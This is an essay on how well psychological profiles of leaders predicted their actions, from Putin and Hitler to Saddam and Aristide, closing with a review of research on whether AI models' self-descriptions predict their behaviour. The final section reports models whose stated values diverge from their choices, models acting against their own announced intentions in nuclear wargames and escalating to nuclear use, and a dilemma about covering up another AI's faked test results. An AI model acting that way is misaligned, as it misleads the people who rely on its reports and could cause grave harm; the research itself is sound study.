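Events can easily explain the later fall in the score without a change in Putin's beliefs. After Russia annexed Crimea, Western governments imposed sanctions, expelled Russia from the G8 and moved troops toward its borders. Putin talked about these acts, and the software counted his references to them. As with George W. Bush after September 11, the scores reflected a change in circumstances that was already widely known.

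### The invasion of 2022

An official who consulted the profile in December 2021, when Russia was massing troops near Ukraine and demanding that NATO stop expanding, could have drawn conflicting predictions from it. The comparison with mainstream leaders would have suggested that Putin was open to bargaining. The conclusion that he was an opportunist might have suggested that he would take whatever the threat could win him but avoid an enormous war. The warning that he used violence when he feared disorder would have suggested an attack. The profile included no guidance on how much weight to give each finding.

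A simple estimate based on Putin's past conduct would have been more useful. In his 22 years as president or prime minister, Russia had entered three new wars abroad, in Georgia in 2008, Ukraine in 2014 and Syria in 2015. That is about one every seven years, or a 14 per cent chance in any given year. The official could have started from that figure and raised it because of the troops. The Biden administration predicted the invasion using troop movements and secret intelligence.

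After the war began, the political scientist Consuelo Thiers compared Putin's scores from two speeches, given on 21 and 23 February 2022, with his scores from 2000 to 2016. She found that he now described a much more hostile world, was less optimistic and felt less in control. His own strategy had changed from cooperation to conflict, and threats and punishments had replaced promises. She concluded that his beliefs had changed radically and that this helped to explain his decision to go to war.

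The comparison can't support such a strong conclusion. It sets two speeches about Ukraine, given in the week of an invasion, against 17 years of remarks on 13 topics, including trade, China and welcomes for foreign guests. Any leader about to announce a war will describe hostile acts by the enemy and threaten hostile acts of his own. He will also make the enemy the subject of many of his verbs, which lowers his P-4 score whether or not he feels he is losing control. A better comparison would have used his earlier speeches about Ukraine, especially those from 2014.

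Thiers gave no scores for the years from 2017 to 2021, so her analysis can't show whether Putin's outlook darkened gradually or he only began to speak differently that week. A steady decline since 2019 would have given governments time to prepare, but a change on 21 February would have given them only three days' warning, with the Russian army already in position. She chose these two speeches because Moscow had repeatedly denied that it meant to invade and, in her view, Putin revealed his true intentions in them. If she is right, his earlier public statements were a poor guide to his intentions.

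Terkulova (2023), in *Leadership style and foreign policy*, avoided one of these problems by using only remarks from before the war. She applied Hermann's trait analysis to about 80,000 words from Putin's interviews and press conferences between February 2020 and November 2021. He scored 0.579 for conceptual complexity, against an average of 0.65 for 214 world leaders. She argued that this low score reflected a black-and-white view of the world that helped lead him to invade.

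This is a reasonable amount of text, but it all comes from one leader before one decision, and Terkulova chose which trait to study knowing what he had decided. If scores follow a bell curve, about 4 per cent of leaders, or eight of the 214, would score as low as Putin. To show that low complexity leads to war, she would have needed to check how often the other low-scoring leaders invaded their neighbors. She also describes low complexity as a consistent feature of Putin's profile. If his complexity was just as low in the years when he didn't invade anybody, it can't explain why he invaded Ukraine in 2022.

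Whether Putin's score even counts as low depends on the comparison group. The seven Turkish prime ministers whom Kesgin scored with the same program averaged 0.564, which would make Putin's score ordinary. Among Hermann's older group of 87 heads of state, anything above 0.56 counted as high, but the coding rules have probably changed since then, so that comparison may not be valid. There is also some doubt about the English translations that Terkulova used. She cites a 2023 study by Hallin, who concluded that accurate trait profiles of Russian leaders require a method designed for Russian.

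### What Dyson and Parent did foresee

Dyson and Parent reported that Putin's hostility to the West had risen since 2014, and warned that he was perfectly willing to "play the thug" when chaos threatened. They never claimed that he would leave Ukraine alone, so it would be unfair to say that the invasion refuted them. They also stated that beliefs are only one cause of behavior, that they had only his public words, and that their results might need revision if his private words became available.

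Dyson had made a similar point in a 2001 profile, which he based on a close reading of Putin's words, without any verb counts. He wrote that Putin would deal normally with those who kept to accepted rules of behavior but considered violence fair against those who broke them, as Putin thought the Chechen rebels had. The profile appeared before the wars in Georgia, Ukraine and Syria.

These warnings fit 2014 better than 2022. In February 2014 crowds had taken over the center of Kyiv and Yanukovych had fled, which may well have reminded Putin of Dresden. In early 2022 Ukraine had an elected government in firm control of its capital. If Putin also saw disorder in Ukraine slipping out of Russia's reach, then the rule covers almost anything he might dislike. Officials could have used it to forecast only if someone had first written down which events would count as chaos.

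To apply Dyson's earlier rule, the official would have needed to know whether Putin still considered Ukraine's government a legitimate partner. Putin gave evidence of his view in July 2021, when he published a long essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that modern Ukraine was largely a Soviet creation. A careful reader could see that he was questioning Ukraine's right to exist as a separate country. A verb count would have missed most of this because the coding system has no category for claims about which peoples are nations.

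Dyson and Parent acknowledged that an opportunist is hard to predict unless one knows how he sees his circumstances. In February 2022, one of the most important circumstances was probably how long Putin expected Ukraine to hold out, which none of the ten indices measures.

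## How accurate were the intelligence profiles?

Operational code analysis, which relies on verb counts, did not predict that Putin was about to seize Crimea. The clinicians who profiled leaders for American intelligence had richer evidence, including secret reports and interviews with people who had known the leader, and they were more willing to predict what a particular leader would do. Their best-known success, also one of the earliest, was Walter Langer's 1943 prediction to the OSS that Hitler would most likely kill himself, which he did on 30 April 1945.

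### Langer's eight endings

William Donovan, who ran the OSS, approached Langer about Hitler in the spring of 1943, and by late summer the agency wanted the report at short notice. Meanwhile, Langer interviewed exiles in North America who had known Hitler. Housden (2006), in *An Early Example of Personality Profiling*, points out that some had their own reasons for talking. Hitler had ordered the murder of Otto Strasser's brother, and Princess von Hohenlohe was offering herself to the OSS as a go-between. In *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler*, Langer called his material "extremely scant and spotty" and admitted filling the gaps with what he knew of similar patients.

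The last four pages of his text discuss eight ways in which Hitler's career might end.

| Possible ending | Langer's estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Natural death | Remote | No, although his health declined badly |
| Flight to a neutral country | Extremely unlikely | He refused to leave Berlin |
| Death in battle | A real possibility | No, although German radio claimed it |
| Assassination | Possible | Officers nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944 |
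| Insanity | Possible, but less likely as he aged | No breakdown of the kind Langer meant |
| Military revolt | Unlikely | The same officers tried to seize power and failed |
| Capture | The least likely of all | No |
| Suicide | The most plausible | He shot himself |

Langer was also right that Hitler would appear in public less and less as defeats mounted. He was less accurate about how and where Hitler would die. He expected "the most dramatic and effective death scene" that Hitler could think of, perhaps with a fanatical follower killing him on his orders. Instead, Hitler married Eva Braun in a brief ceremony, and the next day they both died behind a closed door. German radio then falsely announced that he had fallen fighting Bolshevism.

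Langer thought Hitler would seek comfort in his mountain retreat on the Kehlstein, near Berchtesgaden in the Bavarian Alps, and might finally lock himself in. Hitler left the area for the last time in July 1944 and died in a bunker in Berlin. Langer's mistake came from his psychoanalysis. Visitors reached the Kehlstein house by a long road, a guarded entrance and a tunnel, and Langer concluded that Hitler had built it as a symbolic return to the womb. But Hitler's aide Martin Bormann had the house built, for Hitler's fiftieth birthday, and Hitler seldom went there. The same symbolism could be applied to the Berlin bunker, but it is loose enough to fit almost any room with a heavy door.

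The July 1944 plot shows how much the accuracy of a single forecast depends on luck. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg brought two explosive charges to Hitler's headquarters but had time to arm only one. If he had put both in his briefcase, Hitler would probably have died that day. Langer's prediction that Hitler would kill himself would then not be remembered as a triumph, though his reasoning would have been no worse.

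Langer's most serious error concerned the Jews. He wrote that if a Jew assassinated Hitler, the complete extermination of the Jews in Germany and the occupied countries would follow, but the Germans had already murdered millions of them. *Hitler and Murray's Hitler* (Binion, 2006) describes the Final Solution as still a state secret in Washington in 1943. That excuses only part of the mistake, because the Allied governments had publicly condemned the extermination in December 1942.

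### The evidence behind the hit

Langer expected Hitler to kill himself because Hitler had often threatened to, and because suicide fitted what Langer believed about his psychology. An ordinary newspaper reader could have come close to the same prediction from the threats alone. Langer also noted that Hitler despised the Kaiser for fleeing to Holland in 1918 and had sworn never to capitulate. This evidence, like the threats, does not depend on a theory of Hitler's infancy.

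Psychoanalytic theory produced some very bad guesses. Relying mainly on Strasser, Langer asserted that Hitler's sexual pleasure came from having a woman urinate or defecate on him. Langer wrote that he, his three collaborators and a fifth clinician had all treated patients with this practice and thought the story was probably true, but their experience could show only that such patients exist. He then used the claim to explain why Hitler ate no meat and drank no beer, which he took as a defense against wanting to consume excrement and urine. If Hitler had eaten meat and drunk beer, Langer could have used the same theory to explain those habits as ways of satisfying the wish. Leites's account of the Bolsheviks had the same weakness.

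Langer speculated just as freely about Hitler's early life. He wanted to explain how Hitler had supported himself in Vienna in the year after his mother died, when he was painting and had no job. His "guess" was that Hitler lived with Jewish godparents, who put him out when he failed to get into the art academy. The evidence was an acquaintance's story that Hitler had once taken him to see a rich Jewish man whom Hitler called his father. Langer supposed that the acquaintance had misheard "godfather". But Hitler's family was Catholic, and the Church required godparents to be Catholic too. Historians have since found that Hitler had other means of support that year, including an inheritance and an orphan's pension, and that he shared a room with a friend from Linz for several months.

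Langer labeled this claim a guess and called the whole study speculative. But he used much the same kind of reasoning for the godparents and the Kehlstein as for the parts of the report that proved accurate, so a reader in 1943 could not have told from the method which parts to believe.

### Murray's parallel report

The psychologist Henry Murray, of the Harvard Psychological Clinic, also wrote a study of Hitler for the OSS. *Analysis of The Personality of Adolph Hitler* (Murray, 1943) is dated October, shortly after Langer finished his study. It seems at first to corroborate Langer's work, because Murray too thought Hitler's suicide "not at all unlikely".

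Murray was wrong about the setting of Hitler's death in much the same way as Langer. Housden recounts that Murray imagined Hitler retreating to Berchtesgaden and blowing himself up, along with half the mountain, as Allied troops approached. Murray thought Hitler might instead arrange his own murder, possibly by a Jew, to set off a last wave of antisemitic violence. He also worried that Hitler would die leading troops on the eastern front and leave a lasting cult.

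Langer and Murray discussed much the same list of possible endings for Hitler, so Housden suspected a connection between their studies. He could not establish what it was, because Langer's 1972 book never mentions Murray. Part of the connection is now known, because the declassified title page of Langer's report names Murray as a collaborator. Murray also drew on OSS data that probably included Langer's interviews. Because the two men probably shared sources and ideas, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one man's opinion.

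Murray made one forecast that would not have suited just any losing dictator. He thought Hitler would become more lethargic under pressure and find energy only for planning attacks. Housden sees some truth in this, and the Ardennes offensive of December 1944, which Hitler insisted on against his generals' advice, is a good example. Business Insider's *Here's what US intelligence thought could happen to Hitler in 1943* quotes a much safer prediction by Murray, that Hitler's neurotic spells would become longer and more frequent.

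Much of the report is advice. Murray wanted the Allies to drop leaflets accusing Hitler of planning to desert his people by getting himself killed, so that suicide would look like cowardice. Other leaflets would threaten him with exile on St Helena, where Napoleon was sent. Murray expected Hitler to secretly find exile attractive and give himself up. The Allies would then put him in an asylum and film his tirades until Germans grew bored with him. Housden found no evidence that anybody took much notice.

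Historians disagree about the portrait of Hitler. Binion calls it "useless as a tool for understanding the personality of Adolf Hitler" and an example of the wartime habit of treating the enemy as a medical case. Housden thinks a surprising amount of it holds up, especially Murray's point that Hitler grew up outside Germany and so had an imaginary idea of what Germans were like. But he finds little connection between the hundred-odd pages of personality analysis and the forecasts, which seem to him to rest mostly on common sense. If so, even a perfect record of forecasts would be weak evidence for the value of the psychology.

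### Begin and Sadat at Camp David

In September 1978 Jimmy Carter spent thirteen days at Camp David negotiating with Menachem Begin and President Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Jerrold Post's unit at the CIA had given him profiles of both men. It also made a short film about Begin that, according to Brookings, opened with photographs of concentration camps and Begin's voice repeating "never again".

*The Limited But Real Power of Power Psychology* (Herrington, 2003), a lawyer's review of Post's book on profiling, summarizes the advice on Sadat and Begin. Sadat cared about how history would remember him and had what Post called a "Nobel Prize complex". Begin tended to lose sight of the larger picture when he studied the details of a proposal, and to discuss policy in provocative, emotional language. An American negotiator could therefore appeal to Sadat's place in history and try to keep Begin from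 stopping at each phrase.

The description of Sadat fitted events well. When he packed to leave on the eleventh day, Carter, by his own account, urged him to stay by arguing, among other things, that leaving would damage his reputation as a peacemaker. A month after the summit, Sadat and Begin won the Nobel Peace Prize. Begin's largest concession is harder to trace to his profile. He had vowed not to give up the Israeli settlements in Sinai, and he agreed to let Israel's parliament decide their fate only after Ariel Sharon, a champion of the settlers, telephoned to say that he would not object. To predict that concession, a forecaster would have needed to know about Begin's allies as well as his character.

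Tsao reports in *In Memoriam* that Carter, after thirteen days with Begin and Sadat, said he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles. Carter also wrote in Post's copy of his autobiography that Camp David would not have been possible without Post.

The first of these two claims is about whether the descriptions were accurate, and Carter was in a good position to judge. He had watched both men under great pressure for nearly two weeks, which few readers of a profile ever do. But he had read the descriptions beforehand, and someone who expects a man to fuss over details will notice when he does. He could also hardly have disagreed with some of what he read. Bruce Riedel, the former colleague who wrote Brookings' tribute to Post, calls the judgment about Begin and the Holocaust "self-evident" as well as provocative, and says that Begin brought up the Holocaust in every conversation he had with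 American officials.

The second claim is about what would have happened without the profiles, which Carter could not know. Egypt wanted Sinai back, and Israel wanted to take the strongest Arab army out of any future war. Sadat had gone to Jerusalem the year before. Carter had met both leaders several times, and his ambassadors to Egypt and Israel, who dealt with them constantly, were with him at Camp David.

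Carter also seems to have taken only a limited amount from the profiles. He hoped at first that Begin and Sadat would come to trust each other if they talked face to face. A reader comparing the two profiles might have expected Sadat, who was impatient with details, to get on badly with Begin, who was absorbed in them, and he did. After three days of angry meetings, Carter kept them apart and carried American drafts from one to the other, which worked much better.

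### When would Saddam Hussein retreat?

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and that December Post presented a profile of Saddam Hussein to the House Armed Services Committee. He had left the CIA four years earlier, so the profile was public, and anyone can compare it with what followed.

Post argued that Saddam was a cold calculator rather than a madman. In his account, Saddam wanted to lead the Arab world, felt little guilt and suspected everybody, but had changed course before when it suited him. In 1975 Saddam agreed to the border that the Shah of Iran wanted, in return for an end to Iranian support for Kurdish rebels. In August 1990 he gave up almost everything he had gained from eight years of war with Iran to free troops for Kuwait. Post inferred that Saddam could reverse himself again and leave Kuwait if he saw it as necessary for his survival and could keep his power and reputation.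 If Saddam saw no such way out, Post expected him to use any means available.

The United Nations gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to withdraw from Kuwait. Saddam refused, and the bombing began two days after the deadline. He fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and his troops set more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells on fire. He ordered a withdrawal only in the last week of February, after the allied ground attack had started. He did not use chemical weapons, although he had used them against Iran and the Kurds. He then accepted the ceasefire terms and ruled for another twelve years.

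One can judge Post's forecast a success or a failure. Saddam did eventually retreat, lash out when cornered, and put his own survival first. But he did not retreat in January, when doing so would have saved much of his army, and he held back his worst weapons when he was in the most danger, perhaps because the United States had threatened severe retaliation if he used them. The forecast is compatible with all of this because its two conditions, feeling cornered and seeing a way out, describe Saddam's state of mind. President Bush had publicly refused to help him save face, so a defender of the profile could say that Saddam never had a way out. A critic could answer that he had one in January, when he could have marched home with his army and regime intact. If Post had said in December whether a retreat on Bush's terms would count as a way out, Congress would have had a definite forecast,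 and we could now say whether it was right.

Post published an updated profile in his 2003 book, as the United States was invading Iraq again. Herrington gave it a mixed assessment that May. He took it to mean that Saddam was sane, knew when to retreat, and would not give up quietly. He would therefore have expected Saddam to handle the months before the war much better, instead of trusting that the Americans would not attack without United Nations approval.

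Herrington thought the other half of the forecast, that a defeated Saddam would bring destruction on Iraq and himself, was "likely accurate". The Americans had taken it seriously enough to send special forces to secure oil fields and dams before the main ground campaign. Only a few wells burned. The forecast may have been right and the raids prevented the disaster, or Saddam may never have intended it. Interviews with his officials after the war suggest that he expected to survive, in which case he would have wanted to keep his oil fields. He did not fight to the death either. When American soldiers found him hiding in a hole near his home town in December 2003, he had a pistol but did not fire it.

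### Aristide and the hospital in Montreal

The CIA's assessment of Jean-Bertrand Aristide got a basic fact wrong. Aristide, a Catholic priest, won Haiti's presidential election in December 1990, and the army overthrew him in September 1991. In October 1993, while the Clinton administration was trying to return him to office, Brian Latell, the intelligence community's senior analyst for Latin America, briefed members of Congress on the assessment. It described Aristide as mentally unstable and included a report that he had received psychiatric treatment in Montreal in 1980. Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed restoring Aristide to office, called him a psychopath on the Senate floor.

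Aristide denied the story. In December the *Miami Herald* reported that the hospital had no record of treating him. This doesn't rule out treatment elsewhere, but the CIA had given a specific place and date, and the only public check did not support them.

It is unclear how the story reached the agency, but Aristide's enemies clearly had good reason to spread it. *The New York Times* reported in November 1993 that the CIA had for years paid senior members of the Haitian military. An analyst who relied on such men would have been depending on a leader's enemies, as Langer did when he listened to Strasser. A false medical history could also distort the agency's assessment more than a hospital psychiatrist's, because the psychiatrist would have been able to examine Aristide in person.

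The story would also have been poor evidence for a forecast even if true. A man who sought treatment thirteen years earlier may have recovered, and many people with psychiatric histories hold demanding jobs. Congress needed to know whether Aristide would govern by law if American troops restored him, and his eight months in office were more relevant to that question. Just before the coup, he gave a speech that many Haitians took as encouragement to burn his opponents alive.

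Clinton restored Aristide to the presidency in October 1994. Aristide called for reconciliation, disbanded the army, and handed over to an elected successor in February 1996, although many of his supporters wanted him to serve the three years he had lost in exile. Judged on that term alone, the CIA's warning that he was "unstable" would look wrong. His second presidency, which began in 2001, can be read as support for the warning, since armed gangs loyal to him attacked his opponents and he left the country during a revolt in 2004. But this support is weak, because the warning had no date attached and "unstable" will eventually fit a great many politicians.

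### What is a correct forecast worth?

These cases are too few and too different to yield a hit rate. Calculating one would first require forecasts with numerical probabilities. When Langer called suicide the "most plausible" ending, he might have meant a 30 per cent chance, with 10 per cent for each of the other seven endings, or a 70 per cent chance. In 1951 Sherman Kent, who helped to run the CIA's estimates office, asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they all agreed that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

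Forecasts are easy to score when they give numerical probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. If Langer meant 70 per cent, his score for suicide is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If he meant 30 per cent, it is 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

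The profiler must also be compared with a rival. If Langer's method always picks the right ending, it would have named suicide with a probability of 1. A rival that picks one of his eight endings at random would have named it with a probability of 1/8. The hit therefore favors the method by eight to one, the highest ratio possible in this comparison. If the method is right only half the time, the ratio drops to four to one.

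Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds that the method works gives the updated odds. A sceptic who gave the method a one in ten chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 8 to 9, or about 47 per cent. So even on the most generous assumption, this sceptic should still think it slightly more likely than not that Langer was lucky.

The answer depends heavily on the rival. The percentages in the last two rows below are only illustrations.

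| Rival forecaster | Chance the rival gives to suicide | Most that the hit can favor Langer's method |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the eight endings at random | 12.5% | 8 to 1 |
| Knows only how often cornered autocrats kill themselves | 5% | 20 to 1 |
| Knows Hitler's threats and vows, but no psychoanalysis | 50% | 2 to 1 |

Tsao, who headed the CIA unit that does this work, says that people ask whether an autocrat will "do a Hitler" whenever one is cornered, but that such suicides have been rare. Partisans shot Mussolini, Noriega surrendered, rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi, and Bashar al-Assad flew to Moscow. This rarity makes Langer's forecast more impressive, because a forecaster who knew nothing about Hitler himself would have bet against suicide. It also makes the forecast a bad model for other cases, because if one cornered autocrat in twenty kills himself, an analyst who always predicts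 suicide will be wrong 95% of the time.

The last row is the fairest test of the psychoanalysis because it compares Langer's forecast with what any attentive reader of Hitler's statements could have predicted. By that comparison, Langer's correct prediction counts for very little. If he meant only a 30 per cent chance by "most plausible", the attentive reader's forecast was better than his.

All these ratios also assume that someone chose Langer's report for scoring before knowing whether it was right, but the report is famous because it was right. If a hundred profilers each chose at random among eight endings, about twelve or thirteen would be correct, and a historian who heard only about those would think profiling was accurate.

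Outsiders have no way to correct for this when the work is classified. Tsao writes that Laurence Cove once predicted a negotiation would probably be futile because of the foreign leader's personality. Tsao doesn't name the leader or say what happened, so outsiders can't check the forecast or find out whether American negotiators gave up early because they believed it. In *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century*, Dekleva concedes that some of Post's predictions were wrong but doesn't say which. Tsao does describe one failure of a sort, an assessment of a major world leader that Post fought for a long time to publish and that came out on the day the leader died.

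Herrington jokes that the profiles of Hitler, Saddam and Bill Clinton all describe men who had lousy childhoods and came to think themselves rather special. He may not have meant this as a serious criticism, but it shows another weakness of the profiles. A forecaster can't use a story that fits two dictators and an American president to predict which of them will start a war.

### Forecasts for the negotiating table

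Practitioners can fairly answer some of this criticism by saying that they were mostly not trying to predict single events. According to Dekleva, Post was willing to make predictions but put more weight on understanding a leader in ways that would help American diplomats negotiate with him. Tsao also remembers Post insisting that an assessment be "actionable", meaning that readers should learn from it what behavior to expect and how to approach the leader.

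Profiles are easier to use well in a negotiation than in forecasting a war. If an American president appeals to Sadat's sense of history and gets nowhere, he finds out within the hour and can try something else, with little harm done. In Epstein's terms, negotiators are dealing with a run of acts. The question of whether Saddam will leave Kuwait comes up only once, and a government that has planned on the wrong answer may not be able to recover.

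Advice about how to handle a leader is a forecast. Someone who recommends appealing to Sadat's place in history is predicting that he will concede more in response to that than to, for example, an offer of wheat. A researcher could check such advice against the records of the talks, ideally by asking people who had not read the profile to judge how each leader responded to each approach. Dekleva says a profile's influence is impossible to measure, because editors cut and reword it before it reaches the president, and some officials distrust psychiatrists or prefer their own instincts. That makes it hard to say what a profile contributed to an agreement, but researchers can still check whether Begin got lost in the details as predicted.

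## Do an AI model's stated values predict what it does?

Profilers of foreign leaders assume that a leader's words are related to his actions. People who use large language models would like to assume the same about the models. A bank considering whether to let a model handle customers' money needs to know the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model. It will answer hundreds of questions about itself, but its answers are useful only if they help predict what it does later.

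### Giving a model a personality test

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) sets out a careful way to do this. The main test was a standard 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each prompt (the text a model responds to) began with a few lines of invented biography, such as "I like to remodel homes", and an instruction to answer in keeping with them. Then came a statement to rate on a five-point scale, such as "I am the life of the party". The researchers took the rating to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They presented each statement separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They combined 50 biographies with five versions of the instructions and five of the scale, which produced 1,250 sets of answers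 from each of 18 models.

Models trained only to continue text gave almost meaningless answers. For the largest such Llama 2 model, scores on two tests of the same traits had a correlation of zero. The correlation was 0.82 for the version trained further to follow instructions and 0.90 for GPT-4o.

The researchers also had four models write social media posts as 2,250 imaginary people, each with one trait set to one of nine levels. A program then rated the personality the posts expressed. These ratings correlated with the models' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

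But the same character description produced both the scores and the posts. A model told to play an extremely anxious person will rate itself as anxious and write anxious posts. The result shows that a model can keep up a part across two kinds of writing, but the bank can't infer from this how the model will behave when nobody has given it a part. The comparison with people also makes the model look better than it should, because the researchers set traits at extremes that are rare in real life, and a wider range of scores usually raises a correlation.

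### Self-descriptions and behavior

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models can have coherent personality profiles that fail to predict their choices in behavioral tasks. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that the questionnaire was partly responsible, since broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too. They compared the Big Five with questions about a specific act, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game that rewards and punishes risk. The other tasks tested whether models gave in to social pressure, reported their confidence honestly and avoided stereotypes. Each of the 11 models did each task about 54 times, with small changes to its settings and instructions.

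When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior fairly well, with correlations of 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for giving in to pressure and 0.22 for the card game. No Big Five trait did better than 0.07 on these tasks. The correlation for stereotypes was −0.59, so the more firmly a model said it would avoid bias, the more biased its answers were. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this reversal, which also occurs in people.

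The average correlation also differed greatly between models. It was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is from the same company.

A model that can still see its earlier answers may simply stay consistent with them. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations, which is closer to how people use models. The connection between self-description and behavior disappeared for giving in to pressure. It remained for stereotypes, where training seems to have fixed the behavior, and for honesty. Giving the models a character to play made their self-descriptions steadier from one conversation to the next but did not make their behavior match those descriptions.

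These correlations show whether a model's answers and behavior change together when its instructions change slightly. But a bank choosing among several models needs to know whether the model that describes itself as the most cautious really is the most cautious.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with a questionnaire written for language models. Its 300 items cover habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Contreras gave each item to 25 models 30 times, and the answers formed five reliable scales. He then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

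The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. For guardedness, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, but even those self-descriptions barely predicted how many words the models wrote.

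The raters often disagreed, which limited how high these correlations could be, but the limit was at least 0.55 on every scale. With 25 models, the standard error of one correlation is about 0.2, so Contreras could have missed a moderate correlation on a single scale. The average correlation across all five scales is more certain, and the upper limit of its 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.18.

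Contreras also had three language models rate the responses. Models' self-descriptions of how well they adapt to and engage with the user correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ones. The evidence for this difference is weak, but if the difference is real, a company that used models as judges could conclude that its questionnaire worked when human ratings would not support that conclusion.

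### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between the preferences people state and the ones they reveal through their choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues studied stated preferences by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and some alternative. If a model's answers are consistent, researchers can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model generally chooses the outcome with the higher number. They can't do this if the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and argued that these models were developing value systems of their own.

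A model's ranking of outcomes may be coherent and still have no effect on what the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models would produce better work for outcomes they ranked highly. They did not, although urging them to make an effort did improve their work. The paper concludes that an alarming preference found through such rankings is not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for incentives, but a model might still act on the preference when its task requires it to choose between the outcomes it ranked.

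Whether a model's stated values match its choices can also depend on which answers the researcher allows. Most studies force a model to choose one of two options, even if it has no real preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models give a neutral answer to abstract questions about values, and their stated preferences then agreed much better with their forced choices in concrete scenarios. When models could also be neutral in the scenarios, many consistently chose to be, and the correlation fell to about zero or below.

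*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. When models estimated what a person would pay for various items, no single set of utilities could reproduce the estimates. This is only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares what models say they value with what they choose in 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has faked test results, but reporting it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind it, and the 16 values are ranked by their wins, much as chess players are ranked by their results.

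GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked directly, but it came first in their choices. The correlation between the stated rankings and those revealed by the models' choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With 16 values, a correlation has to be at least about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant, so these results show no detectable relationship rather than a reversed one. The revealed rankings were more consistent across settings than the stated ones were across wordings.

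Chiu and colleagues then tested whether the revealed rankings could predict other harmful behavior. They compared 28 models' rankings with their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model will help with things like cybercrime. Models that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.51), while those that ranked care for others higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with the scores, compared with about one expected by chance.

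This is some of the better evidence that a model's values can predict its behavior in a new situation. But a company that trains its models hard to refuse dangerous requests may also train them to protect privacy. In that case, a forecaster who knew only which company made the model might predict its behavior just as well.

The study's other main result was that choices reflecting truthfulness were 78 per cent less likely to involve seeking power. This is harder to interpret because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risky behaviors in each choice, so the link may partly reflect how that model uses those terms.

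The choices in these dilemmas are also answers about imaginary situations. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models from ten companies carry out the tasks they chose. All 20 had similar preferences among questions and among occupational tasks. To that extent, a forecaster could predict one model's choices from the others' choices, without studying that model. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from decisions with uncertain outcomes, and found that these estimates described later actions substantially better than stated preferences did. Post likewise preferred to judge leaders by their past reactions.

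### Models as national leaders

The closest parallel to profiling a foreign leader is a game in which a model plays one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models made decisions for imaginary countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models.

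Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used multiple-choice questions instead. They wrote 400 scenarios, each with two or three possible responses, and varied the countries involved. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B were significantly more inclined to escalate than the other models tested. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, Claude and GPT models were among the models that tended to choose ways to reduce conflict.

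*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, came closest to testing whether models do what they say. Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced its intended action, and privately chose an action. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which counted as 1,000 on a scale the models could not see. Twelve games had a deadline. The win–loss records exclude the three games in which a model played itself.

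| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |

An analyst who relied on the CSIS results would have been surprised that Claude used nuclear weapons in more games than the other models. But the two studies tested different versions of the models, and answering separate questions is quite different from trying to win a long crisis.

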